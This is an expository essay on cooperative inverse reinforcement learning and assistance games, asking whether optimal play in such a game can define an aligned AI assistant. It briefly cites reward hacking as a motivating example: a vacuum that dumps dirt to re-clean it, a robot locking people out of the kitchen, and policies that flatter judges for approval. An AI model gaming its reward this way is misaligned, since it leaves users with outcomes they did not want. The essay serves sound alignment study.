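# Optimal play in an assistance game as a definition of an aligned assistant

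## Why define alignment by a game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. Both share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it, mostly from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model. Papers usually call the players the human (or user) and the robot, though the robot can be a chatbot.

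A game with rules and scores can be played well or badly. This suggests defining an AI assistant as aligned, meaning that it acts for what its user actually values, if it plays its side of the game optimally. The game might still be a good model of assistance even if that definition failed.

### Machines with a fixed objective

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to step in once they have started. He warned that anyone using such a machine must first be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener thought such failures happen because two agencies "essentially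 foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose but communicate it incompletely. The Berkeley model, developed more than fifty years later, has a similar structure.

A smaller example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner. A *reward function* is a rule that turns what happens into a number, such as one point for each bit of dirt the robot sucks up. A *policy* is a rule for what to do after any possible history, such as "suck if the floor here is dirty, otherwise move on". When rewards depend on chance, the robot compares policies by *expected value*, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A room with an even chance of holding ten bits of dirt or none is therefore worth five points. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount, the optimal policy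 for this vacuum is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes two ways a system can go wrong. It can fail at its task, as when a self-driving car crashes because its vision is poor, and better engineering helps with this. It can also succeed at the wrong task, as when a recommender promotes addictive or extremist content because that content holds people's attention. Better engineering makes this second kind of failure worse, because a more capable system finds more of the gaps between the stated goal and the intended one, and people will trust it with more.

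The vacuum's designer could patch the reward by giving points for a clean floor instead of for cleaning. But the robot could then score very well by locking the family out of the kitchen, and the designer would have to patch the reward again. The alternative is to treat the reward function as unknown and have the robot learn it.

Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its user prefers coffee or tea, and uses probabilities to represent this uncertainty. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each preference before it has seen the user do anything, here one half. *Bayesian updating* revises these probabilities by multiplying each by how likely that kind of user was to do what the robot just saw, then rescaling them to add up to one. If coffee lovers brew coffee on nine mornings in ten and tea lovers on one morning in ten, seeing the user brew coffee once raises the probability that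 they prefer coffee from 50% to 90%. These rates are a *human model*, an assumption about how people with given tastes behave. A robot with the wrong rates will reach the wrong answer by the same arithmetic, often with just as much confidence.

### Learning a reward by watching

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for doing this and noted that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour. As a rule of thumb for choosing among them, they suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed policy scores much higher than the alternatives.

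Even so, some saw IRL as a route to alignment. A researcher's retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, describes the plan to run IRL on a large stock of recorded human behaviour, recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the simple version, where a robot watches a person, learns the person's reward function and then acts on it.

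One problem is that the robot may adopt people's desires as its own. It can learn from their morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink a cup of coffee. The person would like to find the coffee ready after washing. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to get reward for the person. Learning about the person's reward function then makes it better at that.

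The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the behaviour it observes is an efficient way to do the task, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. A good teacher would stop to explain, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't account for either, because it treats every action as an attempt to make the coffee.

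A simulation in the same paper measured the problem. A robot watches a demonstrator move across a grid whose cells carry different rewards, then starts from a random cell and has to collect reward alone. An efficient demonstrator heads for the best cell and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that cell is. A teaching demonstrator, which allows for how the robot learns, passes through both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot's shortfall relative to a robot that knew the true rewards was smaller after the teaching demonstration than after the efficient one. The experiment supports the claim that efficient behaviour can teach badly, but because both demonstrators were algorithms, it leaves open whether real users would teach any better.

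The same problem arises with language. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that under IRL a person cannot describe a goal in words, since talking would only show the system how the person would like it to talk. An instruction works only if the speaker chooses words for their effect on the listener and the listener interprets them as chosen for that purpose, so a model of instruction needs two players.

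### From hidden goals to assistance games

Researchers were already studying machines that help with an unknown goal before 2016. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treated the user's goal as a hidden part of the world that the assistant must infer. Its intended uses ranged from organising office work to helping people with dementia. The longer 2014 journal version, with the same title, modelled the problem as a "hidden goal" decision process. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the user takes, but not the goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to open. User and assistant share one objective, and the assistant counts all rewards from the user's side. In tests on two game-like tasks and on finding folders on a computer desktop, the assistants saved users substantial work.

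Fern and colleagues' formulation already contains much of the assistance game, but it treats the user differently. It writes the user's policy into the description of the problem, as a fixed rule that "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant adapts to the user, who is treated as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a second decision-maker, so a solution has to cover the user's choices as well as the assistant's. The user has a reason to teach, because the user gains when the assistant understands, and the assistant has a reason to learn, because it gains when the user does well. Neither teaching nor learning has to be added as a goal. However, "the optimal assistant" no longer has an obvious meaning until someone says what the user is doing, which the problem description already did when the user was fixed.

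Russell presented the idea to a wider public in *Human Compatible* (2019). In slides from a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he noted that the field had defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives, and he proposed calling a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *ours*. The slides then give three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

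The name changed around the same time. Russell (2020), in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, describes the assistance game as "originally" a CIRL game and as one formal version of the new model among possible others. Hadfield-Menell, who uses the terms a little differently, told Filan that CIRL is the simplest of a larger family of assistance games, including some where users are still learning what they like. Both names refer to the same game when there is one user who knows the reward and one robot that does not. "Assistance game" is now the usual term, used for example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

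### A problem, a property and a design

The 2016 abstract offers CIRL as a "formal definition of the value alignment problem". Defining the problem is different from defining an aligned system or proposing a design, though researchers have used assistance games for all three.

Defining a problem means stating what the players know, what they can do and what counts as a better result. The rules of chess do this. They specify what counts as a win, but not how well someone must play to be a good player or how to build a chess computer. Russell credits the CIRL papers with a similar contribution, because they let researchers discuss alignment between one human and one AI system in more technical detail than before.

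Assistance games can be proposed as a design for an assistant. *Assistance Zero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, presents them as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games an analytical tool "first and foremost". He told Filan that building a system as the solution to one would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because inference methods at the time could not track the right kinds of uncertainty. Someone can accept his doubts about building such a system and still think the game defines the problem correctly.

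A definition of an aligned system is a test that sorts systems into aligned and unaligned, or at least ranks them. Russell's "beneficial" is one such definition, and systems can meet it to different degrees. "Plays the assistance game optimally" would be another, but the 2016 paper does not say that a system is aligned exactly when it plays optimally. That further claim needs its own defence, even though a solution to the alignment problem ought to be an aligned system.

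The definition needs care because the problem, as the paper states it, leaves out a kind of misalignment that the property should cover. Employees have desires of their own, and economists study how employers can use pay to get good work from them anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment in AI, by contrast, comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. But as Shah notes in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, training may produce a network that pursues a different objective from the one its trainers specified, even if they specified the right one. The game doesn't explain how a robot could come to have such an objective. A definition based on optimal play could still count the robot as misaligned, provided that its objective makes it play worse than it could. Shah also describes a different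 approach, intent alignment, which asks for a system that tries to do what we want. Paul Christiano's definition of alignment is of this kind.

Alignment can be defined by more than one kind of game. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey an alternative to the assistance game in which two policies compete for the approval of human judges. In its simplest form, a policy is aligned if no other policy beats it in more than half of the comparisons. This definition works even when preferences are circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), a pattern no reward function can reproduce. But because it relies only on the judges' choices, an answer that flatters the judges and serves them badly can win. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes a related criticism of RLHF, which optimises for approval of single outputs when long-term outcomes are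 what matter. An assistance game separates what the user values from what the user approves, but it has to assume that there is a fact about what the user values.

### What a definition has to do

A definition of an aligned assistant must first get the clear cases right. The vacuum that dumps its dirt has to fail, and the assistant that has the coffee ready has to pass. An assistant that drops the cup while trying to bring the coffee is also a clear case, but a harder one for this definition. By Hadfield-Menell's distinction, it failed at its task but nothing was wrong with its goal. It still did not play optimally, so a literal reading of "optimal" rules it out along with the vacuum, and probably every assistant anyone has built.

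The definition must also not be circular. If alignment means doing what the user truly values, and what the user truly values means whatever an aligned assistant would do, neither has been explained. The assistance game avoids this by including the user's reward function in the model from the start, as a fact about the user that doesn't depend on what the robot does. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this starting point is itself an assumption. A robot in the game can be unsure which utility function (the economists' near-equivalent of a reward function) its user has, but not whether the user has one. The paper also objects that the framework turns facts about how people behave into standards for how a machine ought to behave. This second objection seems too quick, because behaviour in the game is evidence about the reward and does not create it. A robot with a sensible human model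 can watch someone break a diet without concluding that the person wanted the diet to fail. But the difficulty returns for anyone who has to build the human model from behaviour alone.

Finally, the definition must apply to systems one did not design, because most people who need to know whether an assistant is aligned are buying, regulating or using it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formalises alignment through Russell's three principles, two of which concern the robot's objective and what it is uncertain about. A designer can build these in, but an outsider examining a trained language model will not find a list of possible reward functions with their probabilities. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) argues that work in this tradition has dealt mainly with how a system might learn aligned behaviour, and much less with how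 to evaluate a system already in use. Optimal play has an advantage here because it concerns behaviour, which an outsider can observe without knowing how the system works inside. But the outsider must compare that behaviour with the optimal policy. Working out that policy requires the user's reward function, or at least reliable probabilities over the candidates, and the game assumes that only the user knows the reward.

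## The game and its optimal policies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as a Markov game with identical payoffs. In a *Markov game*, what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and on what the players do now. *Identical payoffs* means that both players receive the same reward at every step. The formal definition is a list of parts:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

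Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the parts of the game with a small example in which a user and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The user wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot directly which one she wants.

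| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions open to the user and to the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Each new unit joins the count |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the user observes | Sandwich or soup |
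| R | Reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the dish the user wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | Probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know | Nothing ready, each dish equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor from 0 to 1: a reward one step later counts γ times as much | Any value below 1 favours an early dinner |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the user observes θ. In each round, both players observe the current state and choose an action. Both receive the reward and see each other's action, and T determines the next state. In the 2016 version the players choose simultaneously, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* the robot sees the user's action before choosing its own. The difference is minor, because a simultaneous game can make the players take turns by alternating which player's action has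 an effect.

The robot earns the reward but doesn't observe it. Its policy can depend only on past states and actions, because the robot could often infer θ if it saw its rewards. The user's policy can also depend on θ. For simplicity, θ stays fixed throughout the game and is drawn from the robot's prior over rewards, so that prior is correct by construction.

The value of a pair of policies is the total reward they produce on average, after discounting:

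$$V(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The team optimum is the pair of policies with the highest value. That value is an average over chance events in the world and over every possible θ, and therefore over all the users the robot might have met.

### Why teaching and learning pay

Nothing in the list gives points for teaching or learning, but both help both players because the reward is shared, and neither player scores if the robot helps to make the wrong dish.

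In the kitchen, a user who wants soup and cooks as if she were alone might start with bread, meat or tomatoes, since soup needs all of them. If she starts with bread or meat, the robot can't tell which dish she wants. Hadfield-Menell found that in the optimal pair she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup, and does nothing in the first round if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup. In his simulations with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pairs always made the right dish. Pairs in which the user cooked as if alone made the wrong dish up to half the time, even though the robot responded to her as well as it could.

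The same incentive limits how much the robot learns. An optimal robot has no reason to find out anything about θ that wouldn't change what it does, and the user has no reason to teach it. Judging an assistant by how accurately it can describe its user's values is therefore different from judging it by whether it plays optimally.

### One planner instead of two

Planning for two players who see different things is usually much harder than planning for one. If two robots are pushing a box and each has only its own sensors, each must allow for what the other may have seen and how it will respond. Researchers call this kind of problem a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. With a single decision-maker, it becomes an ordinary POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility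 for the hidden part.

Some two-player problems can be turned into one-player problems. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the players see. Because the right action may depend on something only one player knows, the coordinator gives each player a rule of the form "if you privately see this, do that" rather than a specific action. The players then follow their rules mechanically.

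The smallest example has two players, who both see one shared yes-or-no signal. Each also sees a private yes-or-no signal and then chooses between two actions. A full strategy covers four combinations of signals, so each player has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator knows the shared signal, so it needs only a rule for each player's private one. Each player has four such rules, which gives 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared signal, or 32 pairs to check instead of 256.

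An assistance game suits this method particularly well. The robot has no private information, so its "rule" is just an action. The user's only private information is θ, so her rule is a table that gives an action for each value of θ. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the robot to prepare meat and give the user the rule "tomatoes if you want soup, nothing if you want a sandwich". It then watches what she does and updates its belief about θ. Her action reveals θ under this rule, but would reveal nothing if the rule were "prepare meat in either case". The choice of rule therefore determines how much the user's next action reveals, and the coordinator can weigh that information against the loss from a wasted turn.

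The coordinator's instructions depend only on what both players can see, so each player can work them out privately and follow them without an actual coordinator. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies the two players might have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this equivalence to prove that every assistance game corresponds to a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state consists only of the state of the world and θ.

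It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. After a hundred dinners, the robot can discard its record of who chopped what and keep one probability for each possible value of θ. The user's policy in this pair depends on the current state, the robot's belief, and θ itself.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) simplifies further by letting the user's policy depend only on the state and θ. It cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal user policy has this form. But in the 2016 result the user's policy also depends on the robot's belief, and in general it has to. If a signal doesn't change the state, a user who ignores what the robot already believes will either never send it or keep sending it forever.

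To update its belief correctly, the robot must also know the rule behind the user's actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the update explicitly depends on the user's entire policy. Under the optimal policy, a pause in the kitchen means the user wants a sandwich, but it means very little if the user has gone to answer the phone. The theorem that the robot needs to remember only its belief therefore assumes that the robot knows how this user behaves for every value of θ.

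### What the reduction saves

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the general problem with two or more players has no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exact methods for a single-agent POMDP take exponential time. For a problem of size 5, an exponential such as 2^n is 32, while a double exponential such as 2^(2^n) is over four billion.

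The general problem is hard in large part because private histories get longer every round, and a rule needs an entry for every history a player might have. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports that two players with two possible observations per step already have 16,384 joint policies over three steps. In an assistance game, the user learns her one private fact at the start, so her rule needs no more entries as the game goes on.

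The number of options at each step can still be large. Malik and colleagues point out that it equals the number of user actions raised to the power of the number of possible values of θ, multiplied by the number of robot actions. With two recipes, the kitchen has 4² × 4 = 64 options per step, and with ten it has over four million. They found a way to avoid listing the user's rules, but planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation.

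Finding optimal policies can be hard even in a game with a single round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a game in which a user sees θ and makes one move, then the robot makes one move and the game ends. In the paper's hard cases, the user's move affects the reward only through the information it gives the robot, and the reward is either 0 or 1. If the user has ten possible signals, the robot can plan at most ten different responses, so the best pair of policies uses the ten responses that together satisfy the most users. Choosing those responses is the maximum coverage problem. Guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best achievable reward (exactly, 1 − 1/e) is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP.

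The example also bears on whether optimal play is a good definition of an aligned assistant, because an optimal robot can fail a particular user completely without making a mistake. Value is an average over the prior, so the pair is still optimal even though users who aren't satisfied by any of the ten responses get nothing.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a game small enough to solve by hand. The user makes two items, and the robot sees them and then makes many more. Each option is a pair giving the number of paperclips and then the number of staples. The user chooses among (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), and the robot among (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0). Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting.

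A robot that ignored the user would do best to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. The user's own two items add 1.5 on average if she makes her favourite kind, for a total of 51.5.

Now suppose that she makes her favourite and the robot learns from her choice. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half, so its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. Under this belief, ninety staples are worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5, well above the 50 it would get from making both, so it makes staples. Together, the two players make 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). The same reasoning with paperclips gives 92θ. Averaged over all users, the pair earns 92 × 3/4 = 69.

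The robot needed only the mean of θ here because the reward is linear in θ. Making *p* paperclips and *q* staples has expected value

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[\theta] + q\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[\theta])$$

and the spread of the belief drops out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result for games with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot acts alone. Once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act as though the mean of its belief were the truth. If, for example, users made two staples only when θ was below 1/3, a robot that saw two staples should act as though θ were 1/6.

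Once the robot can no longer learn, its optimal policy depends only on the mean of its belief about θ, but while it can still learn, the spread also matters. A robot that knows θ is exactly 1/2 and one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 have beliefs with the same mean, so without further learning both make 50 of each and expect a reward of 50. If they could ask one question first, the answer wouldn't help the first robot, but it could raise the second robot's reward to 90.

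The user can do better than showing her favourite. Suppose the robot answers (0,2) with 90 staples, (1,1) with 50 of each and (2,0) with 90 paperclips. Her choice of two items is then really a choice among 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She should switch from staples to the mixture where

$$92(1 - \theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

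and from the mixture to paperclips where 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. A user who only showed her favourite would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half.

A user with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by making one of each. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which gains her 4.1.

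The robot has no reason to change its responses when the user behaves this way. If it sees one of each, the mean of its belief is 1/2, so making 50 of each has an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either kind. This pair of policies is also optimal for the team. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues observe that the team optimum in any one-round game can be found by searching over the robot's policies and letting the user respond to each as well as she can. The robot has only 27 policies here (three possible responses to each of three actions), and none of the other 26 does as well.

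Teaching benefits users with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, and the rest do as well as before. The gain is zero at either threshold and rises to 5 at θ = 1/2, so its graph forms two triangles, each with base 5/92 and height 5. Their combined area is 25/92, or about 0.27. The team optimum is therefore worth about 69.27, compared with 69 when the user shows her favourite.

That improvement is small mainly because there was little left to gain. A robot that knew θ from the start would bring the total to 69.28, so the three-way signal captures almost everything that perfect knowledge could add. The robot learns only which of three ranges θ lies in, but that is nearly all it needs to choose among the three things it can make.

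### Demonstrations on a grid

The paperclip game has a consequence for robots that learn from demonstrations. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a user who demonstrates the task as though nobody were watching, but the user's best response to that robot is to demonstrate differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate the method's assumption, because doing so helps them.

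A grid simulation shows how large the effect can be by comparing an efficient ("expert") demonstrator with a teaching ("instructive") one. A cell's reward depended on how close it was to each of three points in some runs and ten in others. The robot knew where the points were but had to learn how good or bad each one was, on a scale from −1 to 1. It used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, throughout.

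The instructive demonstrator worked out how much time near each point the robot would expect to see from someone with the true preferences, and then looked for a path that matched those proportions while still earning reward. The experimenters measured the robot's regret, meaning the reward it lost by acting on what it had inferred instead of on the truth, and how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages over the 500 sampled reward functions, and lower is better in every column:

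| Demonstration | Regret, 3 points | Distance from true rewards, 3 points | Regret, 10 points | Distance from true rewards, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With three points, the instructive demonstration nearly eliminated regret. With ten, it cut regret by nearly three quarters, although the robot's estimate of the rewards was hardly more accurate than before. This fits the paperclip game, where the robot can do much better without learning much more about θ, as long as it learns the parts that affect its choices. The size of the effect also depended on how rational the robot expected its demonstrator to be.

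The regret figures measure only the robot's performance after the demonstration, so they leave out whatever reward the instructive demonstrator gave up while teaching. The experiment also did not test the team optimum, because the robot's learning method was fixed and the demonstrator only approximated its best response. It shows that expert demonstration can be far from optimal, but not how good the best pair of policies would be.

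### Agreeing beforehand

A team optimum is a pair of policies, and the two players need some way to settle on the same pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the optimal pair as the best the two can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the user learns θ, and said that computing it is not the same as solving the practical problem. The calculation treats both players as though someone could program them, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality" for the human. They thought it might still help in training people to be better teachers, and they left for later work the question of how two independent players come to agree.

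Without an agreement, the players can settle on policies that are not optimal. In the paperclip game, suppose the robot takes (1,1) to mean a weak preference for staples and responds by making 90 of them. The user then has no reason to make one of each, so she goes back to making only her favourite. Since she never makes one of each, the robot's response to that choice does not lower their payoff. Neither can do better by changing alone, so their average payoff stays at 69, although 69.27 is possible. Hadfield-Menell proved in his thesis, using a different example, that this can happen in assistance games.

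In that example, a user demonstrates a route across terrain where lava makes no difference. The robot will later have to choose between a region with lava and one without. Half of all users want the lava and half want just as strongly to avoid it, but they agree about everything else. If there are two equally good routes to demonstrate, the user's choice between them can serve as a code, with left meaning lava and right meaning no lava. The opposite code works equally well, so each gives an optimal pair of policies and nothing in the game favours either. But if the user follows one code and the robot follows the other, the robot picks the wrong region every time, even though each policy belongs to an optimal pair.

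## Three meanings of optimal, tested on cases

The team optimum is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, but the assistant's developer controls only the robot's. The reward this policy earns depends on what users do and what they want. A claim that a robot's policy is "optimal" must therefore specify which users and whose probabilities it assumes. The word has at least three possible definitions, and the same policy can be optimal under one but not another.

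### Three candidate definitions

Write $V_P(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ for the expected total reward of a pair of policies when θ has the distribution *P*. One option is to find the best pair for the game's own prior, P₀, and require the robot to play its part in it:

$$(\pi^{H*}, \pi^{R*}) \in \arg\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} V_{P_0}(\pi^H, \pi^R), \qquad \pi^R = \pi^{R*}$$

Such a robot plays *its half of the team optimum*. The definition assumes an ideal user who plays the other half, and doesn't account for real users.

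Another option begins with the users the robot really has. If *h* is the policy those users follow and *D* is the distribution of θ among them, the robot should play the *best response to the actual user*:

$$\pi^R \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_D(h, \pi)$$

The remaining option puts the robot's opinions in place of those facts. Its human model ĥ stands in for *h* and its prior P̂ for *D*, which gives the *optimum by the robot's own beliefs*:

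$$\pi^R \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\hat P}(\hat h, \pi)$$

In the theory, the three meanings of optimal can coincide. Suppose that θ follows P₀, that users play their half of the team optimum, and that the robot knows this. Then the robot's beliefs are correct, and its half of the optimum is a best response to the users, since otherwise a better pair of policies would exist. The choice of definition matters only when these assumptions fail, as they can with real users.

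The paperclip game shows how the definitions differ. Suppose that, out of habit, every user who prefers staples makes one of each item, while every user who prefers paperclips makes two paperclips. In the team optimum, the robot responds to one of each by making 50 of each. With these users, that earns 51 from those who prefer staples and an average of 69 from those who prefer paperclips, or 60 overall. The best response to these users is to make 90 staples after seeing one of each, which raises the overall average to 68.75. A robot that expects users to make their favourite item would also make 50 of each, because it would infer from one of each that θ is exactly one half. It would expect to earn an average of 69 but would actually earn 60.

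Of the three meanings, the robot's half of the team optimum looks like the weakest definition. It requires the robot to follow its part of a joint plan that users have never seen, and there may be several such plans. In the lava example, a robot that follows the wrong code for its user would still meet the definition.

An experiment in Minecraft illustrates the other two meanings. In *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helps a player build a house whose plan only the player can see. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of how players behave and trained the assistant to respond to that model as well as it could, which means they aimed for the optimal policy under the robot's own beliefs. To test assistants with other players, they built eight human models, trained an assistant on each, and ran it for 100 rounds with every model it had not been trained with. One of these assistants later played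 with real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. If ratings are a fair guide to reward, a better policy for those people existed, so the assistant was not the best response to them, however well it responded to its model.

### A distribution over users, and whose

The best response to the actual user includes an average over *D*, which may seem out of place in a definition of one person's assistant. It would seem simpler to take this user's true θ and choose the policy that earns the most reward with her.

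But such a policy needs no evidence. The user with θ = 0.49, for example, slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, a robot that always makes 50 of each serves her better than one that learns from her choice and makes 90 staples. Scored on her θ alone, the first robot passes and the second fails, even though learning from users earns far more on average. The first robot ignored her and made a lucky guess, which few people would call assistance.

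Fern and colleagues use an assistant that knows the goal from the start, which they call an oracle, only as a benchmark to measure how much worse an assistant does when it doesn't know the goal. As a definition, the oracle would rule out every assistant that has to find anything out.

The average need not run over different people. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the user's preference can change from round to round, and they compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies for the whole sequence of preferences. A user who wants coffee on some mornings and tea on others therefore supplies a distribution of her own. If she wants coffee every morning, however, the best pair in hindsight makes coffee without looking at her, and the lucky guess is back. (Their assistant has a chance of catching up, because it sees the reward after each round. The robot in the 2016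 game doesn't.)

So somebody has to choose a distribution for the definition. The game provides one, P₀, but nobody has announced one outside the game. If we used the robot's own prior, the definition would partly become optimality by the robot's own beliefs. A robot convinced that everyone wants staples could then ignore every user and still meet the definition.

That leaves the people the robot serves, but they can be grouped in many ways. In an office of tea drinkers, a robot that sees someone pick up an empty mug should probably bring tea. But perhaps most of the night shift drinks coffee, and perhaps the nurses on that shift don't. Narrowing the group far enough leaves one person and her true θ, which is the lucky guess again. A sensible place to stop is at what the robot can observe, so *D* should describe the distribution of θ among users who look alike to the robot when it starts.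 The formal game already allows this because P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, so the robot can start with different probabilities for θ on the night shift and the day shift.

This answer implies that moving the robot to an office of coffee drinkers may stop it being optimal, although nothing inside it has changed. That is odd, because people don't usually think a machine can lose its alignment by being moved, but it follows from a definition that describes how a robot fits a population.

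Experimenters avoid the question by deciding what their users want. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each player a house to build from an existing dataset and kept other houses for testing. Their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant could help only by relying on what houses tend to look like. An assistant optimal for those houses may be useless to someone building a bridge.

### Trying to do what the user wants

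None of these definitions mentions what the robot is trying to do. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on intent, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, counted it among the simplest definitions to have caught on, but pointed out that, read literally, it could cover the whole field of AI.

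Christiano modeled the aligned assistant on a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such a person can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or be wrong about what the boss likes, and still be trying to help. Christiano meant "aligned" to describe the assistant's motives, and treated knowledge and ability separately. On this view, teaching the assistant more about H makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

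One of Christiano's examples is an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Whether this assistant is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the statement is false, because H wants oranges and the assistant is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), it is true, because the assistant is trying to get whatever H wants, and apples are its best guess. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading and counted the assistant as aligned.

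The optimum by the robot's own beliefs comes closest to this of the three candidates. The robot's objective is the user's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and the robot acts on its best guess. Christiano wrote that an aligned assistant should decide whether to ask about the fruit by considering how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. The optimal robot weighs the same three things. Suppose the right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 2 and asking a question reduces the reward by 1. An assistant that is 90% sure of apples expects 9.2 from buying them without asking and 9 from asking, so it should buy them. At 80%, the figures are 8.4 and 9, so it should ask.

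Even when judged by the robot's own beliefs, optimal play requires error-free calculation, a prior and a model of the human, none of which Christiano's definition requires. For this reason, Shah later described intent alignment as something like a generalisation of assistance games. A system that is trying to help will probably keep track of what its user cares about and try to learn more, but it might not assume, as the game does, that the user has a fixed reward function and knows it.

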